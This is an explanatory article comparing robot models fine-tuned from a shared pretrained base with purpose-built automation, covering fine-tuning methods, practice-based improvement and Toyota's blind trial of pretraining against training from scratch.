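# One robot model fine-tuned for each customer, compared with purpose-built systems

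## What it means to adapt one robot model to each workplace

Most industrial robots repeat one programmed movement in surroundings that engineers have arranged for it. In the last few years, some robotics companies have instead trained one large neural network, called the base model, on recordings of many manual tasks. For each customer, they then train a copy of the base model a little further on that customer's job, a step called fine-tuning. The companies present the result as general-purpose automation. Sceptics answer that a model that needs new training at every workplace is a set of single-purpose models built from the same base, and that machines engineered for one job still do most of the work customers pay for.

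Both descriptions can fit the same product, so an example helps. At a packing station in a warehouse that ships online orders, a worker receives a bin holding a paperback, a bottle of shampoo and a pair of socks. The worker puts them into a soft plastic mailer, seals it, sticks on the address label and drops the parcel onto a conveyor belt. Robots already do versions of this job. Ultra, which fits robots into existing workstations, packs real orders with models from Physical Intelligence, a start-up founded in 2024 by former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley. In *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026), which includes partners' own accounts, Ultra explains that conventional automation had failed at order packing because workflows and items vary, the packaging bends, and the robot has to work with other machinery.

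### From camera image to arm movement

A robot's policy is the program that controls its arm. At each moment it receives camera images, the positions of the joints and usually an instruction in words ("put the socks in the mailer"), and it returns a movement. The policy is written as a function π_θ(a | o, ℓ), the probability of movement a given the observation o and the instruction ℓ. The θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Much of the dispute about copies and shared models is about which data determine these weights and whether two customers can use the same ones.

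The model's billions of numbers are too many to set by hand, so they are learned from examples. Each example, called a demonstration, is a recording of a person doing the job while steering the robot or while wearing or holding a recording device. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says that somebody steers the robot through the task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the result. In the simplest version, training adjusts θ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible by lowering the average of −log π_θ(a | o, ℓ) over all the recorded moments. Many newer models are trained with a different formula for the same purpose.

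Copying is less reliable in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. If the mailer slides an inch further than it ever did for the demonstrators, the policy has to choose a movement from a picture unlike any in its data. If that movement is slightly wrong, the next picture is even less familiar, and the errors build up. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. A new lamp or a knocked camera can also cause it. Often, a person takes over briefly (an intervention), and engineers add the correction to the training data.

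Most current policies of this kind build on an existing model. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, begins as a network trained on images and text, which engineers then train to output robot actions. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the design to Google's RT-2 of July 2023. RT-2 ran in a data centre. It received a camera picture and a question about what the robot should do next, and it returned a short row of numbers: three for the gripper's target position, three for its rotation, and one for how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated dozens of times for one simple task. The model learned what words mean and what things look like from web data. It learned movements from data collected over 17 months, in which people steered 13 robots through kitchen tasks more than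 130,000 times. A robot at a packing station needs both kinds of knowledge, because the web has plenty of pictures of shampoo bottles but very little information about how hard to squeeze one.

Predicting one movement per picture is slow, so many later models predict an action chunk, a short run of movements covering perhaps the next half-second. The robot carries out one chunk while the network computes the next. If, for example, the arm's controller needs a hundred commands a second and the network takes a tenth of a second to compute a chunk, each chunk must hold at least ten commands, or the arm will stop between chunks. With chunks, though, the arm acts on an old picture, so if the mailer shifts in the middle of a chunk, the arm keeps moving toward where the mailer was until the chunk ends. Physical Intelligence lists among its work a June 2025 system meant to keep large VLAs fast and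 precise despite such delays.

### Where the weights come from

Pretraining is the broad stage of training that produces the base model. Physical Intelligence pretrained π0, its first base model, on open-source recordings and its own data from eight different robots. The company chose the tasks, which ranged from clearing dishes and routing cables to packing items into envelopes, without a particular application in mind. Generalist AI pretrained its GEN-1 model on recordings of people doing physical work with wearable devices instead of robot data, while Skild AI relies on simulation at very large scale. According to Rivière and Denain (2026) in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, these companies are all betting that broad pretraining produces better robots than training from scratch on each task.

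Fine-tuning then starts from the base model's weights and trains on the packing station's demonstrations. The resulting weights are θ_station = θ_base + Δ, where Δ is the change from training on the station's data. Each station gets its own Δ and therefore its own copy of the model. A model fine-tuned for a single task is a specialist, regardless of what it started from. A from-scratch policy instead starts from random weights and trains only on data from the one task.

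Post-training is a broader term that also covers reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task itself and training makes the choices that ended well more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the whole task. At the packing station, the reward might be 1 if a sealed, correctly labelled parcel reaches the belt and 0 otherwise, and training would increase the expected reward. Learning from a reward frees the policy from the pace and habits of whoever gave the demonstrations, but somebody has to define the reward, and the robot usually spoils some parcels while it learns.

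### Three ways to automate the station

The warehouse could order a purpose-built system, a cell whose hardware, software and surroundings are all designed for this one job. A machine feeds the mailers and holds each one open at the same spot, rails keep the bins in line, and the arm travels a fixed path between known points. The cell may include some machine learning, such as a small network that finds the socks in the bin. Rivière and Denain describe the simplest systems of this type, such as an arm that welds the same joint on one car frame after another, or one that moves vials between fixed positions in a pharmaceutical plant. The engineers remove variation so that the robot doesn't have to handle it. When the warehouse changes its brand of mailer, someone has to re-engineer part of the cell.

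Fine-tuning a copy of a shared base model leaves the station more or less as it is. Workers record demonstrations, engineers fine-tune the model, the robot tries the job, and its failures show which demonstrations to record next. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes a service that now lets outside developers run this loop themselves. They upload data, start the fine-tuning on Physical Intelligence's computers, and let the finished copy control their robot over the network. When the company released the weights of π0 in February 2025, it also expected people mainly to fine-tune them on data from their own robots. At Ultra's stations, remote staff step in when the model has trouble, and their corrections become data for the next version. Switching to a new brand of mailer requires, at worst, another round of demonstrations.

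The warehouse could instead use a generalist as it is, with a single set of weights for many tasks. A supervisor at the packing station would type an instruction or show the robot what to do, without training the model. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes how to do this with a demonstration. An operator places one recorded demonstration in the model's context, which is the thirty seconds of recent input it works from, and the robot then attempts the task with its weights unchanged. The hope is that nobody will have to do anything when the mailer changes.

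### The weaker claim and the stronger claim

People who defend the shared base model often conflate two claims. The weaker claim is that a shared base is the starting point that needs the least work for each new job. Physical Intelligence comes close to this claim when it credits its models with reducing "the data and effort needed to adapt to new tasks, environments, or robots", which implies that somebody still has to do the adapting. The stronger claim is that one model can do new jobs without retraining. Generalist AI describes the promise of a robot model as being able to "walk up to a robot, and get it to do any task". Physical Intelligence has a similar ambition, a model for any robot and any task, but the service it offers relies on the weaker claim. A video of a fine-tuned copy of the model packing parcels can support the weaker claim at most, though viewers can easily come away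 believing the stronger one.

One way to test the weaker claim is to give a base model and a from-scratch policy the same demonstrations from the same station and compare their success rates, or count how many demonstrations each needs to reach the same rate. If the base needs fifty and the from-scratch policy five hundred, pretraining has helped, but the base is the cheapest start only if it also costs less than a purpose-built cell. That comparison has to include the cost of recording, computing and remote staff on one side, and of the engineers who would have built the cell on the other. The claim fails if the from-scratch policy does equally well on the same data, or if the cell is cheaper at the same reliability. It also fails if the base does much better at fifty demonstrations, but the system needs five thousand to be acceptable to a warehouse and the from-scratch policy has caught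 up by then.

The stronger claim needs a stricter test, which would involve freezing the model's weights, taking the robot to a packing station that contributed no data, and counting successes over many rollouts. The testers should first search the pretraining data for near-copies of the station, to check that it is new to the model. The success rate must also be high enough that a customer would pay for it. A single failure would be only weak evidence against the claim, because nobody seriously means that the model can do every task. Strong evidence would be fine-tuned copies that keep beating the unmodified base model by a wide margin, across many stations and successive generations of models.

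Such tests are usually called "zero-shot", which can mean that the model had no training data from the task, the site or the robot. The label is useful only when the writer specifies which of these was missing. A test that gives the model one demonstration in its context is harder to classify. The model isn't retrained, because its weights don't change, but someone still has to supply an example of the task.

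Either claim can be true without the other. If only the weaker one holds, a fine-tuning service still makes good sense. If only the stronger one holds, a generalist might pack parcels with no retraining, but at a third of a worker's speed and with a data centre behind it, so a purpose-built machine with rails could be cheaper per parcel. The difference between the claims may also shrink. Generalist AI likens its briefest fine-tuning to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". If adaptation took only a few minutes everywhere, the effort of retraining would hardly be an objection. Each customer would still have separate weights, though, which somebody would have to test and replace whenever the base model changed.

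### General over what?

A system can be general across tasks, sites or embodiments. An embodiment is the robot's physical form, meaning its arms, grippers and sensors, and where they are placed. Suppose a model packs parcels, folds shirts and sorts car parts, all on the same pair of arms in the same laboratory. It is general across tasks, but nobody knows yet whether it would work under the lighting in a real warehouse. Suppose another model can only pack parcels, but does so in forty warehouses it has no data from. A parcel company would much rather have the second model.

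Generality across robot bodies is separate from both. The forty-warehouse policy may fail if the owner swaps the two-fingered gripper for a suction cup, because the movements that lifted a shampoo bottle with the gripper no longer work. Another policy might control five makes of arm but work at only one station. The base model behind GEN-1 is unusual because its pretraining data contain no robots. When engineers fine-tune it for a first job, it adapts to the task and to the robot's body at the same time. Any generality it has across robots therefore depends on fine-tuning being easy, since the same weights do not run on every arm without it.

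Purpose-built systems can also work at many sites. The builder can install the same cell in forty warehouses because the cell comes with its own rails, lamps and mailer feed, which keep the robot's immediate surroundings the same. This may be all the generality an owner wants in a warehouse with spare floor space, but it is no use in a kitchen or on a building site.

### Who holds which view

Physical Intelligence argues for the shared base by analogy with language software. Someone building an app that needs to understand text now pays to use an existing language model instead of training one, and the company wants robot builders to be able to do the same. It reasons that warehouse automation or robotic surgery already takes an entire company, and that few such companies would succeed if each also had to develop physical skill from scratch. Generalist AI goes further. It expects the cost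 of adaptation to become negligible once pretraining passes a certain scale, at which point the weaker claim would more or less become the stronger one.

*OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into its main research group after finding that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra could be applied to robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI apparently regards robotics as "no longer a special problem", a view that would make even a shared robot model unnecessary.

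Skeptics raise separate objections about transfer and money. Rivière and Denain accept that pretraining helps but find that developers rarely demonstrate transfer to new objects, places and tasks. Until developers do, Rivière and Denain expect purpose-built automation to outperform a robot trained on a single task. Some engineers go further and doubt that a large network belongs at all in a station where the work can be made repetitive. On the business side, TMTPost's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* (2026; the title asks whether the OpenAI of robotics has arrived) reports that selling a robot model still tends to mean a private installation, delivery project by project, and responsibility for whether the finished job passes the customer's inspection. Firms sell custom engineering the same way, and the robot model business scales about as well. Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue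 yet* (2026) takes the claim in its title from a Bloomberg report citing people familiar with the fundraising. The company is two years old and may not have started charging customers, and Dina also notes that Skild AI put its annual run-rate revenue above $100 million in September 2026.

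## How a base model is fine-tuned for one customer

With a shared base model, most of the work left for each customer is the cycle of recording, training and testing. Physical Intelligence found that its partners' problems had little in common, but the way to fix them was much the same each time. One robot encountered an inside-out garment, another couldn't keep an ingredient in its scoop, and in a factory a part landed in the wrong position.

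### Defining the job and recording it

Before anyone records anything, the warehouse has to decide what counts as a packed parcel, including whether a crooked label or a packing time of four minutes is a failure. _π*0.6_ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) gives definitions of the kind a customer would need. To pass the box-folding task, the robot had to turn a flat cardboard sheet into a box, label it and stack it in a crate within 600 seconds. It had 200 seconds to make espresso, and it failed if it spilled the coffee or dropped the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the grounds. People then judged each attempt on several qualities and combined their judgements into a single verdict of success or failure.

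Without the time limit, a robot that took an hour over each box could score 100%, so the team also measured throughput, the number of successes per hour. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends a longer list of measures, including completion time, how often the robot recovers from a failure, how often a person has to step in, and the number of safety incidents. A warehouse manager would probably look first at how often a person has to step in, since a robot that needs help with every tenth parcel still needs somebody close by.

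The demonstrations usually come from the customer's own robot, because each recorded moment pairs its camera images with the command sent to its arms. Amin and colleagues used two six-jointed arms with a camera on each wrist and a third between them, and recorded joint positions fifty times a second. The amount of data varies widely by job. In *Adaptation and Generalisation of a Vision-Language-Action Model on a New Embodiment*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Skrodelis (2026) notes that π0's developers tried one, five and ten hours of recordings on five tasks and found that the simpler tasks needed less. Generalist AI says GEN-1 needs about an hour of robot data per task.

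### What the training maximises

Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights to maximise

E_D [ log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_t, ℓ) ]

Here D is the set of the customer's recordings, o_t is the observation at moment t, ℓ is the instruction, and a_{t:t+H} is the chunk of H movements that the person made next. E_D is the average over the recordings. The formula is the earlier copying rule, applied to a chunk of movements instead of a single movement.

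A chunk is a long list of numbers. One second of movement for two six-jointed arms, each with a gripper, takes 700 numbers at fifty commands a second. RT-2 generated its few numbers one at a time from a fixed set of values, which would be slow and imprecise for a list this long. π0 and its successors instead use flow matching, in which the network turns random noise into a chunk over several small steps. But the probability that such a network gives to a particular chunk is hard to calculate, so engineers need to optimise something other than the log-probability.

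To make one training example, the program blends a recorded chunk a with a chunk of pure noise ω to get x = ηa + (1 − η)ω, where η is a random number between 0 (all noise) and 1 (all recording). The network f_θ receives x, the observation o and the instruction ℓ, and has to predict ω − a, the difference between the noise and what the person did. Training reduces the squared error ‖ω − a − f_θ(x, o, ℓ)‖².

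Suppose the recording has one joint at 0.8, the noise is −0.2 and η is 0.25. The blend is then 0.05, and the correct prediction is −1.0. Subtracting three quarters of that prediction from 0.05 gives 0.8, the recorded position. When the robot is working, there is no recording, so the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a fraction of the network's prediction. The result is a movement that one of the demonstrators might have made.

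Flow matching starts from noise because people do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach round the left of a shampoo bottle and half round the right, a network that predicted the average movement would drive the gripper into the bottle. With flow matching, the starting noise determines whether the gripper goes left or right.

Amin and colleagues describe the link to the original objective as rough. Under certain assumptions, the negative of the weighted squared error is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the log-probability. Reducing the error therefore raises this bound, but the log-probability, which training is supposed to maximise, may not rise by the same amount.

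Engineers can train all the weights or use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to each layer. LoRA restricts the form Δ can take in θ_station = θ_base + Δ. The main reason to use it, as Skrodelis notes, is that training needs less memory on the graphics processor.

### Renting the procedure

A customer who fine-tunes a base model alone needs machine-learning engineers, computers and a data pipeline. Physical Intelligence's Pi API, which opened in beta on 13 October 2026, supplies most of these. The customer still has to provide the robot, the demonstrations and the tests.

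Chen Xiangyu, a robotics graduate student who was on a start-up's founding team, told TMTPost that the engineering around the model is the easy part, since the gateway, logs and billing are much like those of a language-model service. Chen said the difficulty is building a model that still works after training on a customer's data and keeps working when the robot, site or customer changes.

Physical Intelligence worked closely with a first group of companies to find out how widely its models could adapt. One of them, Actor, has a wheel loader that fills a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab. The group also included CloudChef, AgRobotics, Weave, Ultra and an unnamed dairy company. Physical Intelligence then gave some firms early access to see whether they could improve their robots without its help. These firms included Almond, Chef Robotics, Formic, Yondu, robot.com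 and, again, Ultra.

Only Almond's result comes with a development time. The company makes a two-armed robot called Axol, and after four days of work with the API its team had a model that lets an Axol deburr spacers (remove their rough edges) for use in building more Axols. The video caption gives the four days but no success rate. According to Almond's *Axol*, the team had spent a year putting robots into factories and grocery stores before it launched its own. The four days therefore reflect the work of experienced people using a robot they designed on a part they make themselves. Another early user, robot.com, was similarly experienced. Business Insider reported in June 2026 that it already had nearly forty wheeled humanoids with about a dozen customers, and was developing a custom model with Physical Intelligence.

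Most of these robots ran on models in the cloud, and some had trouble with the network connection. Action chunks let a robot keep moving while it waits for the next reply, but a reply that takes a full second leaves the arm waiting mid-task. A computer on site would avoid the problem, and TMTPost reports that many industrial and government customers want one anyway because their data isn't allowed to leave the premises. The same article says that if the provider supplies logs and test results but takes no part in acceptance, rollback or compensation, nobody is responsible under the contract when the robot fails.

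### Learning from corrections and practice

Once the fine-tuned copy of the model does reasonably well in tests, the robot can start work with a person ready to take over. This stage produces data that no demonstrator could have recorded in advance. Physical Intelligence's _π*0.6_ (2025), the company's plain-language account of the model, explains why such data is needed. Getting a robot to succeed half the time by copying demonstrations isn't hard, but getting it to succeed every time is hard because small errors build up.

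Amin and colleagues' method, Recap, trains the model on corrections from people who take control of the robot and on the robot's own attempts. Copying those attempts as they are would teach the model to repeat its mistakes, so the method first has to work out which movements helped. This can be difficult because the movement that fails may not be the one that caused the failure. For example, a robot that picks up the portafilter at a bad angle may fail only much later, when the portafilter won't go into the espresso machine.

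Recap handles this with a simple reward. Every step costs one point, a successful finish costs nothing extra, and a failure costs a large penalty. A second, smaller network, the value function V, learns to look at the camera images and predict the total reward still to come. For an attempt that will succeed, this is minus the number of steps left. During fine-tuning, the score of a movement, called its advantage, is

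A = (reward over the next 50 steps) + V(o_{t+50}) − V(o_t)

Suppose that before a grasp, V predicts 1,000 remaining steps, and fifty steps later it predicts 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is fifty steps ahead of the first prediction. If a clumsy grasp instead raises the prediction to 1,100, the advantage is −50 − 1,100 + 1,000 = −150. The bad grasp gets a low score long before the insertion goes wrong, provided that V was trained on enough attempts to recognise it.

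The engineers then use the scores to label each movement. A movement is labelled positive if its advantage is above a threshold set for each task, usually so that about 40% of the robot's own behaviour passes. Corrections by a person are always labelled positive, on the assumption that experts correct well. The engineers fine-tune the model on all of the data, good and bad, with the label added to the input as a few words of text, so the model learns what both kinds of movement look like. When the robot goes back to work, its input always includes the positive label, and the model produces movements like those labelled positive in training.

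This simple method did better than two established reinforcement-learning methods that the team trained on the same T-shirt-folding data. Both struggled to improve on the copy that had learned from demonstrations alone, and one made the robot noticeably slower.

In each round, the engineers train again from the pretrained weights on everything collected for the task so far, instead of continuing from the previous round's copy. They found that this keeps the model from drifting. Because each round replaces the copy, the customer's lasting asset is the recordings more than the copy. *Physical AI* adds that working in batches lets engineers check each new version on the robot before they rely on it.

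The table shows how much data each task took and how the result compares with a copy fine-tuned on demonstrations only.

| Task | Robot's own attempts | Attempts with corrections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | none | throughput up by 50%; success above 90% |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
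| Cardboard boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | throughput doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

Throughput on the box job fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so a customer who judged the method after one round would have dropped it. Recap was also good at removing a single recurring error. The team laid out an orange T-shirt in a position from which the earlier copy often folded it wrongly, for instance with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

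These comparisons measure what practice adds to a copy that has already learned from demonstrations, not how much the base model contributed. They come from the company that sells the model, but the robots ran long enough to make the numbers believable. One made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another assembled and labelled 59 boxes for chocolates in a working factory. At a 90% success rate, one box in ten fails, though most of those failures came from running out of time, which a factory might tolerate more easily than crushed boxes.

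The practice also takes a lot of labour. At five minutes an attempt, the two rounds at the box station come to 160 hours of robot time, spread over three robots. People judged the attempts, reset the scene and supplied the corrections. Amin and colleagues list this dependence on people as the first thing to improve.

### Starting from one demonstration

In August 2026, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to adapt a model with much less human effort. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, they gave π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, one successful demonstration of a new task and had it learn the rest through practice. Their method trains the model on the demonstration, whereas prompting only places the demonstration in the model's context.

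The method has two stages. The first fine-tunes the model on the one demonstration. The robot then generally goes to the right object and attempts the steps in the right order, but it fumbles the grasp or lines things up badly. The second stage freezes that model and trains a small second network, which edits each chunk of actions the frozen model proposes before the robot carries it out. Reinforcement learning improves the edits, with a reward that depends only on whether and when the task is finished. Because the robot may at first succeed only 2–5% of the time, the method stores its successes separately and trains the second network on them more often than they occur.

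The main test used ten simulated tasks, such as putting two groceries in a basket, with fifty rollouts per task and three repetitions of the whole training. The unmodified π0.5 never succeeded. With one demonstration, it succeeded 33.5% of the time on average, and adding practice raised that to 91.2%. Practice without the demonstration failed because the robot never received a reward to learn from.

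Kowshik and colleagues also tried a more obvious kind of practice, in which the model copies its own successful attempts, but this reached only 39%. They examined one moment where that approach failed and found that the movement needed was far from anything the one-demonstration model would propose. Copying its successes could make the model more consistent, but it couldn't supply a movement the model never tried. The editing network could supply such a movement because it can make large changes to the original proposal.

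On three tasks in a second simulator, average success rose from 22.2% to 89.3%. That average excludes a fourth task, loading a cup and a bowl into a dishwasher and closing it, where success stayed at 0% with every method tested. Including it would lower the final average to 67%. The dishwasher task was the longest of the four, so the robot was least likely to succeed at it by chance.

They then tested two pick-and-place tasks on a real two-armed robot, with fifteen rollouts for each measurement. When the robot sorted blocks into containers, successes rose from six to ten, a difference that chance could easily produce. When it put a knife and a donut on a plate, successes rose from four to twelve after five to six hours of practice, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

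The trained robots coped better with changes in the appearance of objects than with changes in their position or shape. When the researchers changed the colours and textures of objects in five of the simulated tasks, average success fell only from 88.7% to 82%. When they swapped the starting positions of two objects in the same five tasks, it fell to zero. Replacing objects with differently shaped ones of the same kind cut success from 92.5% to 29% across four other tasks, although the robot had little trouble with a bowl it could still grasp in the same way. At the packing station, such a robot would cope with a new label on the shampoo but fail if the shampoo and the socks changed places.

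When Kowshik and colleagues gradually moved the objects further from their usual positions during training, the robot closed most of the gap with a model fine-tuned on fifty demonstrations, but it didn't learn new ways of grasping. They also point out that π0.5 probably saw plenty of picking and placing in pretraining, so one demonstration may be too few for assembly or tool use.

### An outsider with an open model

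All of these results come from robot companies or specialist laboratories. For a master's thesis, Skrodelis tried to get the open version of π0.5 to clear a table with a UR5e, a common industrial arm. Physical Intelligence's public code includes everything needed to fine-tune its open models. The company also supplies copies already fine-tuned for a few widely used research robots, but the UR5e setup in Tartu needed its own fine-tuned copy.

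The model didn't work without fine-tuning. Skrodelis got a working policy only after training 87 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights. One training run can save several checkpoints, so there may have been fewer than 87 runs, but the work still required a great deal of testing on the robot. The datasets had at most fifty demonstrations, and the best results came with as few as ten. Results also depended on which demonstrations were included and how many movements the robot carried out from each chunk before the model generated a new one.

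Some of the difficulty lies in details that a hosted service could check for its customers. The joint order, camera assignments and number scaling must all match between training and use. If the scaling is wrong, for example, the robot can lunge when it should make a small correction. The company's own π0.5 first generates the next small step as text ("pick up the plate") and then chooses the movement, but the open code lacks this feature. The developers warn users that they "do not expect every such attempt to be successful".

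In conditions like those of the demonstrations, the finished policy reached 80% task progress, a measure that gives credit for partly completed attempts. Skrodelis then tested 17 changes, one at a time, including changes to the camera positions, the colour of the surface, the clutter on the table and the wording of the instruction. Average progress fell to 40%, and the robot never finished the task under any of the changes. The policy performed fairly well with a different gripper. Moving the wrist camera reduced progress more than moving the shoulder camera, and the instruction had little effect on what the policy did.

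Almond had a newer model, a robot of its own design and a year of earlier deployments, so the API may not account for all of the difference between its four days and these 87 checkpoints. No one has published a test that separates these advantages. In a useful test, a newcomer like Skrodelis would use the hosted service with the same arm and table, and the testers would count the days until the robot reliably cleared the table.

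## What pretraining adds over training from scratch

Almond's deburring model and Skrodelis's table-clearing policy both began as base models. Neither project trained a second policy from scratch on the same demonstrations, so nobody knows how much of either result came from pretraining. Several other groups have made that comparison, testing both policies on the same tasks. The pretrained model usually did better. The smallest gains were a few percentage points, and in the largest, the pretrained model succeeded about half the time while the one trained from scratch never did.

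### A blind trial at Toyota

The most careful comparison is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu et al., 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute. The institute trained a base model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. It collected 545 of those hours itself, across 532 tasks, mostly by having people steer pairs of robot arms. The rest came from public datasets that other laboratories recorded on various robots.

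For each test task, the team fine-tuned a copy of the base model and trained a from-scratch policy with the same network design on the same demonstrations. The design uses a method related to flow matching and produces 16 movements at a time, but the robot carries out only eight of them. Both policies start with an image encoder trained on captioned pictures, so "from scratch" means without robot pretraining. The from-scratch policy trained longer on each task, for 100,000 steps against the fine-tuned policy's 30,000 on real tasks, and 25,000 against 10,000 on simulated ones.

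An operator who knows which policy is running may accidentally bias a robot experiment by placing the object a little more conveniently or waiting a little longer before giving up on an attempt. In Toyota's trials, the operator didn't know which policy was running. The policies ran in random order, and the operator tested all of them from the same starting arrangement before moving on to the next one. The operator recreated each arrangement by lining up the live camera picture with an overlay of the intended scene. Other people then rescored about 27% of the real rollouts, and their verdicts on success differed from the originals in 2.31% of cases.

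Barreiros and colleagues ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on the real robots and 200 times in simulation, for a total of 1,800 real rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Fifty rollouts is a lot for robotics, but the resulting success rates are still imprecise. The researchers calculate that the uncertainty range is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. Below, a "clear" difference is one that passed their statistical test at the 95% level.

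### Tasks the base had already seen

The first tests used tasks from the pretraining data, three on real robots and sixteen in simulation. The fine-tuned copies clearly beat the from-scratch policies when the results were pooled across all the tasks. But in the task-by-task results under normal conditions, the advantage was clear on two of the three real tasks and only three of the sixteen simulated ones.

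Two of the real tasks suggest why. The team had 49 demonstrations of putting a kiwi in the centre of the table, and the from-scratch policy succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 82% for the fine-tuned copy. They had 490 demonstrations of turning a mug the right way up, and the rates were 84% and 88%, a difference of two rollouts in fifty. The tasks differ in other ways too, but it makes sense that a policy with ten times as many demonstrations gains less from pretraining on other people's data.

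In simulation, however, the from-scratch policy did slightly better on the kiwi task, succeeding 13.5% of the time compared with 9% for the fine-tuned policy. The fine-tuned robot often stood still until time ran out. The same fault explains the most striking win for a from-scratch policy, on a simulated task of turning a cup upside down. The from-scratch policy succeeded 68.5% of the time and the fine-tuned policy 33.5%. In 89 of the fine-tuned policy's 200 rollouts, the robot never left its starting position.

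The likely cause is that some demonstrations, especially simulated ones, begin with a stretch in which the arms hardly move because the operator or the software was slow to start. For the simulated tasks, Barreiros and colleagues cut these stretches from the data for fine-tuning and from-scratch training, but left them in the pretraining data. The fine-tuned copy therefore seems to have got the pause from its base. When the team pretrained on cleaned recordings instead, the fine-tuned copies started promptly. A customer who uses a shared base takes on a risk that training from scratch avoids, since a flaw in somebody else's recordings can affect a station whose own recordings are fine.

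Pretraining helped more when conditions changed. In simulation, the team altered the lighting, cameras and surface textures, and the fine-tuned copies clearly won on ten of the sixteen tasks, up from three without these changes. The from-scratch policy clearly won on one, stacking plates from a drying rack, where the fine-tuned copy performed poorly but the researchers found no particular fault in it. On the real robots, the team added unfamiliar objects and clutter, or used a robot station that had supplied none of the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned copies clearly won two of those five comparisons. Pretraining reduced the effect of the changes, but success still fell on most tasks for both kinds of policy.

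The base model could do all of these tasks at least some of the time without fine-tuning. Its pooled results in simulation were about level with those of the policies trained from scratch, but it did worse than they did on the real robots under normal conditions.

### New tasks and fewer demonstrations

A customer's job will usually be missing from the pretraining data, so the tests on unseen tasks are closer to commercial use. The team designed five long tasks for the real robots: clearing a kitchen counter, cleaning a litter box, fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel, setting out a breakfast tray, and coring and slicing an apple. The apple task can take three minutes and ends with the robot wiping the knife and putting it back in its sheath. Each task had between 229 and 533 demonstrations. Because complete successes were rare, the team also counted how many of a task's milestones the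 robot reached, such as grasping the apple or removing the core.

The table gives the number of tasks on which the fine-tuned copy was clearly better.

| Tasks | Measure | Normal conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, real | success | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 comparisons |
| Seen, simulated | success | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Unseen and short, simulated | success | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unseen and long, simulated | success | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
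| Unseen and long, simulated | milestones | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Unseen and long, real | success | 2 of 5 | none reported |
| Unseen and long, real | milestones | 4 of 5 | none reported |

Where success rates on the long tasks clearly differed, the fine-tuned copy did better than the policy trained from scratch. It sometimes completed the breakfast tray, which the from-scratch policy never did in fifty attempts.

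The team then fine-tuned on less data to find out how many demonstrations pretraining could replace. On the five long simulated tasks, with 392 demonstrations each, they estimate that a fine-tuned copy needed less than 30% of the data, or fewer than about 118 demonstrations per task, to match a from-scratch policy trained on all of it. On the real breakfast task, a copy fine-tuned on 15% of the data, about 34 demonstrations, got further than a from-scratch policy trained on all 229. That comparison counts milestones, so it doesn't show that 34 demonstrations are enough to get breakfast onto the tray. Overall, Barreiros and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning needs three to five times less data than training from scratch.

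The value of a pretrained base model depends on how much data the job would need without it. Suppose the packing station would take 400 demonstrations from scratch and 100 with a base model. At two minutes each, including the time to reset the scene, the base model saves ten hours of recording, which costs little compared with a robot. If a robot trained from scratch needed 40,000 demonstrations before a warehouse would accept it, the same ratio would save 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work.

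The ratio may not hold at that scale, though. The Toyota team also pretrained base models on less data, using a quarter, half or all of Toyota's own tasks and none of the public data. When they fine-tuned with 15% of the available demonstrations, each increase in pretraining data clearly improved the results. When they used all the demonstrations, the policy trained from scratch still did worse, but adding the public data to Toyota's own no longer made a clear difference. They conclude that when task-specific data is plentiful, models "pretrained with less data might suffice". A customer who already owns thousands of recordings may therefore gain little from the base model with the most pretraining data.

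### An error in the data and the luck of training

After the trials, the team found a coding error in how they had prepared the pretraining data. Before training, a program rescales each measurement so that most values in its dataset fall between −1 and 1. For some recordings, the program had used the wrong dataset's range. For example, if gripper positions range from 0 to 20 centimetres in one dataset and from 0 to 60 in another, a position of 20 centimetres in the first should become 1, but with the second dataset's range it becomes −0.33.

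Repeating the real trials would have been too expensive, so the team repaired the base model and tested it, without fine-tuning, on the sixteen familiar simulated tasks. It did about as well as the faulty model under normal conditions. Under changed conditions, it did better on four tasks and in the pooled results. The error therefore probably hid some of the benefit of pretraining rather than exaggerating it, although nobody used the repaired model to repeat the comparison between fine-tuned copies and policies trained from scratch.

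Another limitation is that the statistics leave out the luck of training. Training includes random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a second run on the same data ends with different weights w. The chance of success that a given dataset leads to is an average over all the weights that training might produce:

p(success | data) = ∫ p(success | w) p(w | data) dw

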